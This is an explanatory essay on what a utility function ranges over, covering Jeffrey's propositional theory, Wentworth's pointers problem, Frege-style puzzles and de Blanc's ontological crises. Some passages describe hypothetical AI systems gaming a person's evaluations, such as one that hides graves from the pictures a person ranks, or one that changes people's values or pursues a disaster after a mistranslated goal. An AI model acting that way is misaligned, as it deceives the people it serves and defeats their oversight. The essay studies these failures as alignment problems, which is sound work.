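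That restriction excludes some things people want. A widow who is certain that the dead don't come back gives probability 0 to "my husband is alive", so the theory assigns no value to the thing she wants most. One could reply that nobody is ever that certain, or that hers is a wish rather than a preference because it can't guide any choice. But if a utility function is supposed to capture what a person wants, leaving this out seems like a loss. The domain of reductive utility, by contrast, includes worlds in which he is alive, whatever probability she gives them.

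A separate worry is that *V* measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which isn't always a good guide to action. Learning that you are about to go to hospital is bad news because it suggests that you are ill, but that is no reason to stay away. Broome accepts that such objections may count against Jeffrey's theory as an account of how to decide, but argues that they don't affect it as an account of what is valuable. One can also keep propositions as the domain of utility and choose between acts by their causal effects.

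### Belief and desire in a ranking of propositions

We can learn less about what a person wants from their ranking of propositions alone than we can in Savage's theory, because the ranking doesn't completely separate belief from desire.

A person's preferences still reveal something about their beliefs. Suppose *A* and *B* each have a value of 0, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and a third proposition *C* has a value of 10 and a probability of 0.1. No two of them can be true together. Then "*A* or *C*" has a value of 5, and "*B* or *C*" has a value of 2. The person prefers the first because *C* makes up a larger share of its probability, which shows that they consider *A* less likely than *B*. One of Bolker's axioms, called impartiality, says that this test must give the same result whatever *C* is. Jeffrey acknowledged that "the axiom is there because we need it".

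But the test works only for propositions of equal value. Suppose a woman will receive either good news or bad news about her friend. We can describe her as thinking the two equally likely and giving them values of 1 and −1, or as thinking the good news three times as likely and giving the two values of 2/3 and −2. The average is 0 either way. More generally, if all her values lie between −1 and 1, we can replace every probability *P* with *P*(1 + *V*/2) and every value *V* with *V*/(1 + *V*/2) without changing her ranking of any propositions. She may be evenly balanced between hope and fear, or optimistic but with a great dread of bad news, and we can't tell which from her preferences.

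The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this ambiguity may largely explain why economists have paid little attention to Jeffrey's theory. The ambiguity is less worrying for anyone who thinks that people have beliefs apart from their preferences. We could ask the woman how likely she thinks the good news is, and her answer would rule out one of the descriptions. To resolve the ambiguity, the philosopher James Joyce suggests adding conditions on a person's comparative beliefs. With enough conditions, only one probability function fits, and the values are fixed except for their zero point and unit.

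### The button as a proposition

Under Jeffrey's theory, "I push the button some day" is a single proposition with a value of 10, and "I never push it" has a value of −10. The agent doesn't have to read an infinite string to know these values. It needs only a probability for each proposition, which it can update as the days pass.

Suppose you give probability 0.1 to never pushing the button, and 0.9 · 2⁻ⁿ to pushing it for the first time on day *n*. Your expected utility at the start is 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 10 = 8. After three days without a push, the remaining possibilities are pushing it on a later day, to which you originally gave a total probability of 0.9/8 = 0.1125, and never pushing it, to which you gave 0.1. The chance that you will push the button is now 0.1125 / 0.2125, or about 53 per cent, so your expected utility has fallen to about 0.59.

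| Days without a push | Chance of ever pushing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8.00 |
| 1 | 82% | 6.36 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.85 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 36% | −2.80 |
| 10 | 1% | −9.83 |

Pushing the button now would be worth 10, so an agent that compared its options would push it on the first day. The utility function over infinite strings is still uncomputable, but the agent never uses it.

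Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Demski would add shares in utility. These might never pay out, but they would still have a price, as collectors' items do, because traders care what other traders will pay for them. Trading would still push the prices towards consistency with one another. The result would be a set of expectations that no simple trading strategy could exploit too easily, without any utility function.

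This doesn't always get the button pushed. If waiting has some real benefit, such an agent may put off the push every day while expecting to do it later. Its expectations are coherent but wrong. Demski accepts this, and says that the agent's builders would then need a way to tell it to push the button at once.

### A button tied to a random program

Kosoy's first objection is that Jeffrey's theory is incomplete. It relates the value of "*A* or *B*" to the values of *A* and *B*, but it doesn't specify what language an agent's propositions are in, or how the values change when the agent makes an observation. Without these details, one can't prove that the agent will do well at anything. Demski hopes logical induction will supply them, but Kosoy thinks Demski hasn't yet shown that it does. Kosoy also thinks the move to propositions is unnecessary, because Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesian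 physicalism, handles changes in physics and keeps a utility function.

The second objection is about computability. The expected utilities in the table are easy to calculate because the probabilities are simple. Kosoy instead imagines that someone writes a random computer program by tossing a coin for each digit, then runs it on a machine. The button goes down on day *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. One can calculate the chance that the button goes down on any particular day. But the chance that it *ever* goes down is the chance that a random program eventually stops, known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can calculate that number to whatever accuracy we choose.

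If the constant is Ω, the expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10. Running more programs for longer gives a lower bound on Ω that rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close the bound is. So the agent can't calculate the value of a proposition as simple as "this machine is switched on". Kosoy doubts that there are many cases in which the utility function is uncomputable but all the expectations that matter are computable.

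The objection shows that propositions don't always make uncomputable preferences easy to act on, because they sometimes only move the difficulty from the utility function to the probabilities. It doesn't show that nobody could want Kosoy's button to go down. People want many things whose probability they can't calculate, and someone who wanted the button down and could press it by hand would know to press it.

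Kosoy's broader complaint is that researchers don't yet understand the computable cases well enough to need harder ones. Demski includes the harder cases so that a theory of preference doesn't exclude anything a person might coherently want. Kosoy and Demski have different aims. Simple utility functions are a good place to start when proving that an agent can learn, but a function's simplicity isn't evidence that it describes a person.

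### Beauty that nobody sees

Kosoy and Demski also disagree about whether people's values belong to any definite set of concepts. Kosoy finds it fairly clear what anyone who cares about people, Kosoy included, attaches utility to. Such a utility function comes with a model of what a person is, with many adjustable details. Whatever fits the model counts as a person, though the boundary can be fuzzy. Writing the model down would be very hard, but Kosoy is confident that something like it exists.

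Demski asks about someone who values beautiful things whether or not anybody observes them. It is unclear what kind of object this preference applies to. A canyon, a proof and the orbit of a moon might all be beautiful, but they have no obvious parts in common.

Kosoy replies that the preference is ill-defined until someone explains what a "thing" is and what it means for a thing to exist. Someone could value wild nature, if wild nature were among their basic concepts, or could want certain computations to have elegant results. Beyond that, Kosoy doesn't know how to make sense of the idea, and asks for an example as simple as an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible.

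The demand for a definition seems too strict. Suppose a woman learns that a mining company plans to blow up a canyon on a moon that nobody will ever visit or photograph, and pays to stop it because the canyon is beautiful. She couldn't define beauty. But most people couldn't define a person either, and Kosoy doesn't conclude that they can't care about people. The woman just has no settled answer to some further questions, such as whether a canyon that only bats would find beautiful is worth saving.

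Demski's other example is someone who thinks partly like a classical economist and partly like a hippie. This person might see a forest both as timber with a market price and as a living community. They can't combine the two views by giving each a probability, because both may be accurate and they describe different things. Deciding how much each view should count takes philosophical work, and Demski sees no reason to assume that this work ever ends with a fixed list of things for a utility function to range over.

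Kosoy doesn't think a theory of rationality has to explain how people reconcile such pictures. People are only partly coherent, and their preferences change over time. We could learn how they change by observation, but we shouldn't expect a principle of rational choice to predict it. On this view, the economist-hippie has one utility function today and may have another next year. That reasonably describes someone who drifts from one outlook to the other. It is less convincing for someone who changes their mind after thinking hard about what forests are for, because that person would say they had been trying to get the answer right.

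Demski also worries about what Kosoy's agent would do with physics it doesn't yet understand. If it has no opinion about microscopic events and prepares for the worst, it might fear that any unusual experiment could destroy the world. Kosoy answers that the agent isn't completely uncertain about microscopic events, because its prior consists of more detailed versions of its original picture of the world. A separate comment on Demski's essay argues instead that nobody was afraid of moving an electron before people had heard of electrons, and that once people understood electrons, they knew moving one was harmless.

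In Jeffrey's theory, the woman who saved the canyon can give a high value to "there is a beautiful canyon on that moon" without having a finished definition of beauty. The averaging formula connects that value with her other values and with her beliefs about the moon, but it doesn't determine which canyons make the proposition true.

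## Variables in the person's own model of the world

The woman who saved the canyon couldn't define beauty, but she had a concept of it that she could apply to the canyon. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth treats concepts like hers as the inputs to utility. He argues that human values are a function of latent variables in the person's own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people.

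### Four claims about what people value

The argument starts from four claims that most people would accept about themselves:

1. They value things they do not perceive, such as the happiness of people they will never meet.
2. They value how those things actually are, not their own estimate of how they are.
3. They value trees and people, and don't care directly about molecules.
4. Some of the things they value may not exist.

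Together, these claims seem to leave a utility function with nothing to range over. If people value things they never perceive, the domain can't be experiences or observation histories. If they value how things actually are, it can't be their beliefs, because a false belief would count for as much as a true one. A function over physical configurations would take molecules or quantum fields as inputs, but people had values long before anyone had heard of either. The remaining option is real objects, such as trees and people, but that doesn't account for someone who values a thing that doesn't exist.

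Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to *think* they are. If ghosts don't exist, nothing in the world is a happy or unhappy ghost. Wentworth concludes that talking about one's values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programming term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a word.

That seems too strong for most of what people want. Someone who wants an oak to survive knows which part of the world has to survive. Wentworth accepts that "tree" corresponds to a pattern found in many places, and that even an alien with a very different model could recognise it, because examining one tree tells you about others. But nothing in a person's model guarantees that a concept corresponds to such a pattern. Theories of reference try to explain when it does.

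### A model with hidden variables

Wentworth sets the problem up for an idealised person whose model is a causal diagram. It has variables *X*₁, *X*₂, … *X*ₙ, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. The person has a utility function *u*(*X*) over these variables and chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)].

The expectation uses the person's own probabilities, and do(*a*) means that the action sets some variable directly. In the case of the missing friend, an arrow runs from the friend's condition to the letter. If the person has a letter forged, that action sets the letter directly, so the person learns nothing about the friend from it.

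Most of the variables are latent, and more data would not always reveal them. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

A human brain also has no room for a separate variable for each of several billion people. Programmers solve a similar problem with infinite lists by storing a rule. A program can store the list of all even numbers as "start at 2 and keep adding 2", and work out the thousandth entry only when it uses that entry. This is called lazy evaluation, and Wentworth supposes that people's models work the same way. A woman in Leeds might have a rule that every city has bakers, who are happy or unhappy for much the same reasons as bakers in Leeds. Her utility function then covers a baker in Mumbai she has never thought about. She never needs to work out that part, because nothing she does affects him in any way she could predict.

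This partly answers the worry that a person who wants others to be happy has no rule for applying that wish to whole worlds, since her concept of happiness may be the rule. But that concept may not determine whether a patient who has been unconscious for ten years is happy, or whether a hive of bees is. Lazy evaluation explains how a small mind can have values about a huge world, but it doesn't guarantee that those values are defined everywhere in it.

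The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. It gets its name because the latent variables feel to the person like real things in the world, so each is like a pointer to something. Some of them, such as the variables for ghosts and perpetual motion machines, point to nothing.

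### Learning the wrong values

The problem matters in practice when someone else tries to act on a person's utility function, as with the AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and learns from the rankings. Suppose one world in ten contains a mass killing, the pictures show graves in half of those worlds, and the person's utility is 1 without a killing and 0 with one. The person will estimate a world's utility at 0 if they see graves and at 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947, if they don't.

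| What the AI does | Average estimate | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.90 |
| Prevents half of the killings | 0.924 | 0.95 |
| Keeps all graves out of the pictures | 0.947 | 0.90 |

An AI that maximises the person's estimate will hide the graves, which saves nobody. (The person doesn't know what the AI is doing. If they did, clean pictures would reassure them less.)

Having the person rank the AI's actions instead of the pictures would help here, because they would put "hide the graves" near the bottom. But Wentworth points out that people can't foresee all the effects of an action, that their models may be wrong, and that some actions don't fit into their models at all. A premodern thinker, for example, might have had no way to rank genetic engineering.

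Suppose a patient in 1700 wants his humours in balance and ranks bleeding above rest. Bleeding has the higher expected utility under his own model, so an AI that follows his rankings will bleed him. If the AI uses modern medicine instead, its model has no variable for the balance of the humours. A sensible doctor would say, surely rightly, that the patient wants to be well and that the humours were only his theory of how to get there. But the doctor had to judge which variable the patient cared about for its own sake, because the patient's ranking of actions doesn't contain that information.

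Watching what people do has a different limitation. Let *Y* stand for everything that a person's actions can't affect, and add any function *g*(*Y*) to their utility. For every action *a*,

E[*u*(*X*) + *g*(*Y*) | do(*a*)] = E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)] + E[*g*(*Y*)].

The last term is the same whatever the person does, so it has no influence on their choices. A woman who wishes the baker in Mumbai well and a woman who hates him will behave identically if nothing they do affects him.

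Behaviour also depends on what people believe, which an observer can easily mistake for what they value. A man might send money to an aunt he thinks is poor. If she is secretly rich and an observer assumes he knows it, the observer may conclude that he likes giving money to the rich.

### Several problems with one name

These failures have different causes. In 2021 Demski published *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*. The follow-up separates five problems that people had treated as one.

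One problem is that people are bad at evaluating options, so it isn't clear what evaluating them *better* would mean. Wentworth commented that, since people only compare options, the task is to help them compare options that differ in more complicated ways. Another is how to give a machine a small amount of information from which it can learn the rest of what people value. A machine could have the goal of cooperating with people while knowing very little about them.

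Demski also discusses whether any amount of behaviour could determine someone's values. Savage's theorem relies on rankings of acts that nobody will ever face. Stuart Armstrong has shown that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, since a simple explanation can attribute to a person the exact opposite of their values. Even if a machine had correct information about what people valued, changing their values might be easier for it than satisfying them.

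Wentworth's essay is mainly about the remaining problem, which Demski calls ontology mismatch. A machine could have a person's exact utility function and still be unable to use it, because the function refers to things that the machine's model doesn't contain.

Only ontology mismatch directly concerns the domain of utility. In the hidden graves case, the domain poses no problem, because the killings are real and the person just can't see them all. More observation wouldn't solve the problem of the patient with the humours, because humours don't exist.

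### Representations and what they stand for

The claim that utility ranges over a person's own concepts could mean that the inputs to the utility function are the person's representations or the things those representations stand for.

If the inputs to a person's utility function are representations, a man who wants his wife to be happy wants his own model of the world to contain the entry "my wife is happy". A convincing lie would satisfy that want, and so would the experience machine. This view therefore has the same difficulties as a utility function over experiences.

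Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* sets out a tempting argument that you can only choose between states of mind, because the outside world can affect your decisions only through your mind. On this argument, anyone who would die to save others must expect enormous satisfaction in the moments before death.

De Blanc replies that the argument confuses your present mind with your future mind. When you consider a plan, your present mind imagines the futures the plan might lead to. Each imagined future contains your future mind, along with everything else. Your present mind does the calculation, but it can use any feature of the futures you imagine, such as how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream.

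One commenter on the essay objects that an agent has access only to its senses, so any utility it can calculate must be a function of what it senses. That is true of *expected* utility, but the utility being estimated can still depend on something the agent doesn't sense, such as a friend's happiness.

Another comment offers a test in which your best friend is dying and you can choose one of two pills. If he takes pill A, he recovers, but you will always believe he died. If you take pill B, he dies, but you will believe he recovered and moved far away, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Someone who cared only about their own representations would take pill B. Most people would presumably give their friend pill A.

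A person's utility function is expressed in terms of their concepts, but Wentworth clearly means that utility depends on what those concepts stand for.

### Lois Lane's two suitors

A person's utility often depends on which of two concepts they use for the same thing, which shouldn't happen if utility depends on what concepts stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses the example of Lois Lane, who admires Superman and works with Clark Kent without realising that they are the same man. Her case illustrates a puzzle about belief that goes back to Gottlob Frege in 1892.

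Suppose Lois would love to marry Superman and would rather not marry Clark. Since marrying one is marrying the other, she seems to prefer an event to itself. A utility function over world states can't represent this, because there is no possible world in which she marries Superman but not Clark. Jeffrey's propositions don't help if a proposition is a set of possible worlds, because both marriages correspond to the same set. A function over her representations could assign the two marriages different utilities, but then marrying an impostor in a cape who fooled her would give her just as much utility as marrying Superman.

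Mahtani (2017), in *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, argues that a rational person can have different preferences about two claims that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, for example "George Orwell is an author" and "Eric Blair is an author", since Blair was Orwell's real name. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, extends the point to every part of a decision table, arguing that how someone thinks of the states, acts and outcomes can make a difference.

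Mahtani describes two kinds of repair. One keeps possible worlds and explains the difference another way, for instance with Bertrand Russell's theory that names are disguised descriptions. The other replaces possible worlds with states that needn't be possible. Mahtani thinks every version of either repair faces difficulties.

*Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence* (Chalmers 2011) offers a proposal that works well for Lois. It takes the objects of belief to be sets of epistemically possible scenarios, which are roughly the ways things could turn out that reasoning alone can't rule out. In some of these scenarios, Superman and Clark are two men. Suppose Lois gives a value of 10 to marrying a man who can fly and 2 to marrying one who can't, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Clark is Superman. Marrying Superman is then worth 10 to her, and marrying Clark is worth 0.01 · 10 +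 0.99 · 2 = 2.08. She prefers to marry Superman because she is almost certain that Clark can't fly. Once she learns that they are the same man, marrying him is worth 10 to her under either name.

If Lois learns that Clark Kent is Superman and still prefers to marry him "as Superman", she presumably wants a husband who goes on saving people rather than one who spends his life at a newspaper. Ordinary possible worlds already distinguish those two lives, so her case gives us no reason to go back to defining utility over representations. But before she learns the truth, her model treats one man as two, so the domain of her utility function has to include situations that could never be actual.

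How people are described also matters when someone has to choose for a group. According to the ex ante Pareto principle, a policy that gives everyone better prospects is the better policy. Mahtani, in *Frege’s puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle*, argues that whether a policy does so can depend on how we describe the people affected. Suppose either Ann or Ben has an infection, and nobody knows which. One policy gives each of them a benefit of 4. Another gives 10 to the infected person and nothing to the healthy one. Ann and Ben can each expect 5 from the second policy, so it looks better for both. But if we describe them as "the infected person" and "the healthy person", the second policy is worse for the healthy person, who gets 0 instead of 4. Mahtani suggests revising the principle with an idea from the theory of vague terms. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante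 Pareto Principle*, objects that the revision would rule out lotteries as a fair way to allocate things.

### One outcome under two descriptions

Lois's preference depends on her ignorance, but some philosophers think people can rationally value the same outcome in two different ways even when they know it is the same outcome. José Luis Bermúdez defends this view in *Against extensionality*, partly with the example of Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. That outcome can't have a single utility, because it would have to be both higher and lower than the utility of failing his ships and people.

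Lau replies in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that these preferences hold only when other things are equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. A utility function with latent variables as inputs shows how this could work. Suppose obeying the goddess adds 8 to Agamemnon's utility, killing his daughter subtracts 10, and failing his people subtracts 5. Obedience on its own (8) is better than failing his people (−5), which is better than killing his daughter for no reason (−10). The sacrifice he actually faces involves both obedience and killing, so it has a single utility of −2, and both of his general preferences still hold.

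Other effects of description look more like mistakes. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Among people told how many patients out of 100 survived, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent among people given the same data as numbers of deaths.

A utility function can represent even these choices if its domain comes from the person. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts with instructions such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, and otherwise buy Google", instead of a fixed list of states and outcomes. It proves that if a person's preferences between such instructions satisfy certain axioms, then there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent those preferences. The axioms don't require anyone to treat "90 live" and "10 die" as the same event.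 If a person recognises that they are the same, the theory can include the equivalence as one of the person's assumptions about the world.

This theorem supports the idea that the domain of a person's utility can be their own, but it doesn't settle what the outcomes in that domain stand for. A patient who noticed that the two sets of figures were the same would probably want to change one of their answers, in which case the difference in how the figures were presented was never part of what they wanted.

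Intentions may need finer distinctions than preferences do. A dentist who drills a tooth knows it will hurt but doesn't intend the pain. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a person can even intend something under one description and not under a logically equivalent one, depending on the decision they face. The dentist should still count the pain when deciding whether to drill, even without intending it.

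### Happy ghosts

Suppose a man wants his grandmother's ghost to be happy. If his utility depends on his representations, a helper could raise it by hiring a medium to tell him that she is happy, which isn't what he wants. But if it depends on what his concept stands for, the helper can't make the ghost happy because it doesn't exist.

That may not matter much. If he wants it to be true that *if* his grandmother has a ghost, it is happy, then he has nothing to do if there are no ghosts. Demski agrees that the simple example seems harmless, and proposes a harder one. People in a community explain nearly all their values, including honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives, by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep their values and drop the explanation. They might drop everything the ghosts had justified and keep only pleasures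 such as beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have had anyway.

If these people's beliefs already determined how they would react to a world without ghosts, a helper could predict the reaction and act on it. Demski therefore adds that they wouldn't trust their own reaction and would want to think carefully, perhaps with help, before deciding what to value in such a world.

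One commenter on Demski's essay doubts that many people are like this, because few of a person's values depend directly on a belief in ghosts. A father who says he protects his children for the ancestors' sake will go on protecting them even if he stops believing in ghosts. According to another comment, people who burn incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like the smell. These are reasonable points about justifications, but they don't apply to a widower who talks to his wife's ghost every night. He wants her to hear him, and if she isn't there, none of his other values can replace that.

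### Depression as a convenient variable

A concept can also stand for several things that a person treats as one. Demski's example is depression. Suppose we want to model whether a person has each of five symptoms: low mood, poor sleep, fatigue, loss of appetite and trouble concentrating. A model that allows every pattern of correlations needs 2⁵ − 1 = 31 probabilities. If we add a hidden variable, "depressed", and assume that it explains all the correlations, we need only 11, one for how common depression is and two for each symptom. The smaller model is easier to learn and quicker to use, which is a good reason for a brain to have one.

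But the convenience of a variable doesn't show that anything corresponds to it. As Demski notes, many psychologists think that depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Poor sleep causes fatigue, for instance, and fatigue makes it hard to concentrate.

Suppose depression is a set of interacting symptoms rather than a single underlying condition, and a woman wants to be rid of it. A helper shouldn't just convince her that it has gone. Her wish also differs from a wish for ghosts to be happy, because her bad nights and low moods are real. A clinician who understands how the symptoms interact might help her far more than she could help herself. But if a treatment restores her sleep and concentration and leaves her mood as low as before, her concept of depression may not determine whether she still has it. The clinician has to decide how much each symptom matters, and the woman's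 utility function contains only a single variable for depression, with no weights for the symptoms.

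## Carrying a utility function from one model to another

The mismatch between the clinician's model of depression and the woman's can also arise within one person's life. If a man has always thought of depression as one illness and then adopts the clinician's model, he has to work out what his old wish to be rid of depression means in that model.

De Blanc calls it an ontological crisis when the new model no longer contains the thing that the goal refers to. A human example, given on the forum LessWrong, is a believer losing faith in God. Goals that came from the old view of life can suddenly seem obsolete or even meaningless, and the person has to rebuild their preferences around the new view.

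### A goal about temperature

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on the temperature, which depends on how the atoms move, so its utility function takes the movement of atoms as input. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the old utility function no longer has an input.

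Physicists have a quantum definition of temperature that the agent could adopt. But temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms only in classical physics. In quantum physics, the atoms in a crystal keep some kinetic energy even at absolute zero. So "keep the temperature at this level" and "keep the atoms moving this much" were the same goal in the old model but are different goals in the new one, and someone has to decide which of them the agent had.

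### Translating the states

De Blanc keeps the utility function *U* and translates the states of the new model into states of the old one. A new state may not match any single old state, so the translation *φ* assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The agent values a new state *s* at *U*(*φ*(*s*)), its expected utility under that distribution, so the new utility function is *U*∘*φ*. For example, if *φ* matches a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7, and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7.

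Both models are finite and have the same actions and observations. In each, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of the next hidden state after action *x*, and a matrix *A* gives the probabilities of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

De Blanc wants *φ* to depend only on the structure of the models, so the names of the states make no difference. If the two models have the same structure, *φ* should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, *φ* should come close to such a match.

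To find such a map, he adds a second map, *φ*⁻¹, from old states to new ones, although it need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, the agent can use each model to simulate the other. To predict what action *x* does in the new model, it can translate its present state into the old model, use that model to predict the result, and translate the result back. The matrix *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ* should therefore be close to *T*₁ˣ, and *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ. The observations should agree too, so *A*₀*φ* should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁*φ*⁻¹ should be close to *A*₀.

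He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q* is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* · ln(*p*/*q*).

This is 0 when the two are the same. If *p* makes heads certain and *q* gives heads a probability of 1/2, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The method then chooses the pair of maps that makes the following total as small as possible:

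Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹).

The utility function doesn't appear anywhere in this total. What the agent wants has no influence on how the method translates its goals.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor, which the agent thinks has four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

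A hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements, found several solutions. The table shows the best one from ten runs. The last column is an addition that shows what happens to an agent whose original goal was to stand in the third cell from the left.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
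|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end of the corridor carries over to the new model, as most people would expect. De Blanc grants that one could just about argue for stopping a step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The third cell is harder. In the old corridor, it was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, cell 3 is two steps from the left end and cell 4 is one step from the right end. The map favours cell 4, but an agent that wanted to be two steps from a radiator at the left end should go to cell 3. The agent's original utility function doesn't specify which position it wanted, because "third cell"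 covered both descriptions.

One way to check the maps is to translate a cell into the old model and back, which should ideally return the same cell. The two end cells almost always return to themselves, but the middle cell does so only about 28 per cent of the time and otherwise turns into one of its neighbours. De Blanc's statement that the agent can nearly recover its initial information is too generous for the middle cell.

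He also says the method is ad hoc, covers only models of this kind, and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or when the two models divide time into steps of different lengths.

Judging a map by its total error is also risky when an agent will act on it. Suppose the new model has a million states and the map is right about all but one, a disaster that it matches to the best state in the old model. The map is excellent on average, but an agent maximizing utility will try to bring about the disaster. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks the most dangerous kind of translation keeps much of the original goal but adds many errors. People would have a better chance of noticing the problem if the agent's new goal were completely bizarre.

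### Hypotheses that come with an interpretation

Kosoy's instrumental reward functions avoid the need for translation. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy later proposed letting rewards depend on latent variables as well. Kosoy argues that because people keep learning, what looks like a person's model of the world is really a prior over many possible models, and the utility function has to apply to all of them from the start.

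The proposal begins with an *ontological model*, which contains the states that the person cares about and a reward *r* for each. This model is deliberately vague about how the world works. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, as in infra-Bayesianism, instead of a single distribution. Each hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed model with an interpretation map *ι* from its own states to those of the ontological model. The hypothesis's predictions, when translated by this map, must stay within what the ontological model allows. The reward of a detailed state *s* is then *r*(*ι*(*s*)).

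For the corridor, the ontological model could have three states: left end, middle and right end, with a reward of 1 at the right end. A step right from the middle leads to the middle or the right end, with any probabilities. One hypothesis has four cells, with cells 2 and 3 interpreted as the middle. Another has five, with cells 2, 3 and 4 interpreted as the middle. If the agent starts at the left end, takes three steps right and still isn't at the right end, it rejects the four-cell hypothesis. Its goal doesn't change, because both hypotheses already had a cell interpreted as the right end.

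The ontological model has to be vague, because an exact model of a four-cell corridor would rule out what the agent has just seen, and no five-cell hypothesis could fit into it.

De Blanc and Kosoy both evaluate a new state by mapping it to an old one. But de Blanc repairs the agent's values after its model has changed, while Kosoy admits only hypotheses to which the agent's values already apply. This prevents ontological crises, but it makes the interpretation part of the prior. Two hypotheses can contain the same quantum physics and differ only in how temperature is defined. If both interpretations fit the ontological model, the agent can't learn from observation which is right, so its choice depends on which it thought more likely to begin with. Kosoy says it is still unclear what such an agent can be guaranteed to learn.

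Demski argues that an agent helping a person should adopt the person's prior as well as their utility function. If an AI is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person is not, a perfect translation of the person's values into the AI's model can still lead to plans that the person has good reason to distrust. Kosoy agrees, and explains that a helper with the same prior and goals can still do better than the person because it can have better senses and tools. These tools can include a programmable computer, which in effect lets the helper consider hypotheses that are too complicated for the person.

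### Can an agent abandon its ontology?

A commenter on Armstrong's essay about ontological crises objects that some agents can never have such a crisis. If an agent's prior and utility function use the same ontology, the agent cannot leave it. When the agent meets something new, it either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to model its observations in the old terms. The utility function still applies in both cases, but it may no longer apply to what its designers had in mind.

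Suppose an agent can conceive only of classical atoms. It could explain every quantum experiment by assuming that everything around it is a simulation running on an enormous computer made of classical atoms. Its predictions would be excellent, but its temperature goal would now be about the atoms in that computer, and it might let the actual room freeze.

This objection applies to Kosoy's agent too, since its ontological model never changes. How much it matters depends on what that model contains. If the reward is for a warm room, and the model contains little about what warmth consists of, quantum physics can be another detailed account of warm rooms. If the reward is for particular movements of classical atoms, the agent may well end up with something like the giant computer. Most human concepts are more like "warm room", which favours Kosoy's approach. But people can also give up a concept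 altogether, as believers sometimes do, which Kosoy's agent can't do.

One suggestion, from another forum discussion, is to let an agent predict with any model but evaluate outcomes only in its original terms. It could switch to the new terms once they gave the same answers to questions of value. This is a sensible precaution, but the new terms could agree with the old ones about every case the agent has met and still not settle how to value the next one, as with the third cell in the corridor.

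*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent who abandons her causal model after a surprise, and who can put a value in advance on a shift that she can't foresee in detail. Her utility is one of the variables in her model, so it doesn't need a separate translation. The paper treats it as reasonable to assume that she can determine her own utility whatever else she observes, though its results don't depend on this. That assumption suits someone who cares about her own comfort, but not the person whose friend vanished ten years ago, who may never find out how much utility they have.

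### One concept becomes two

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases in which a better model breaks up the concepts that a goal depends on. In one of his examples, an agent that wants as much pleasure over time as possible learns about relativity. A passenger who travels at 87 per cent of the speed of light ages ten years while twenty years pass on Earth. If the passenger is happy throughout, the agent has to decide whether that counts as ten years of pleasure or twenty. Armstrong suggests that, depending on the answer, the agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

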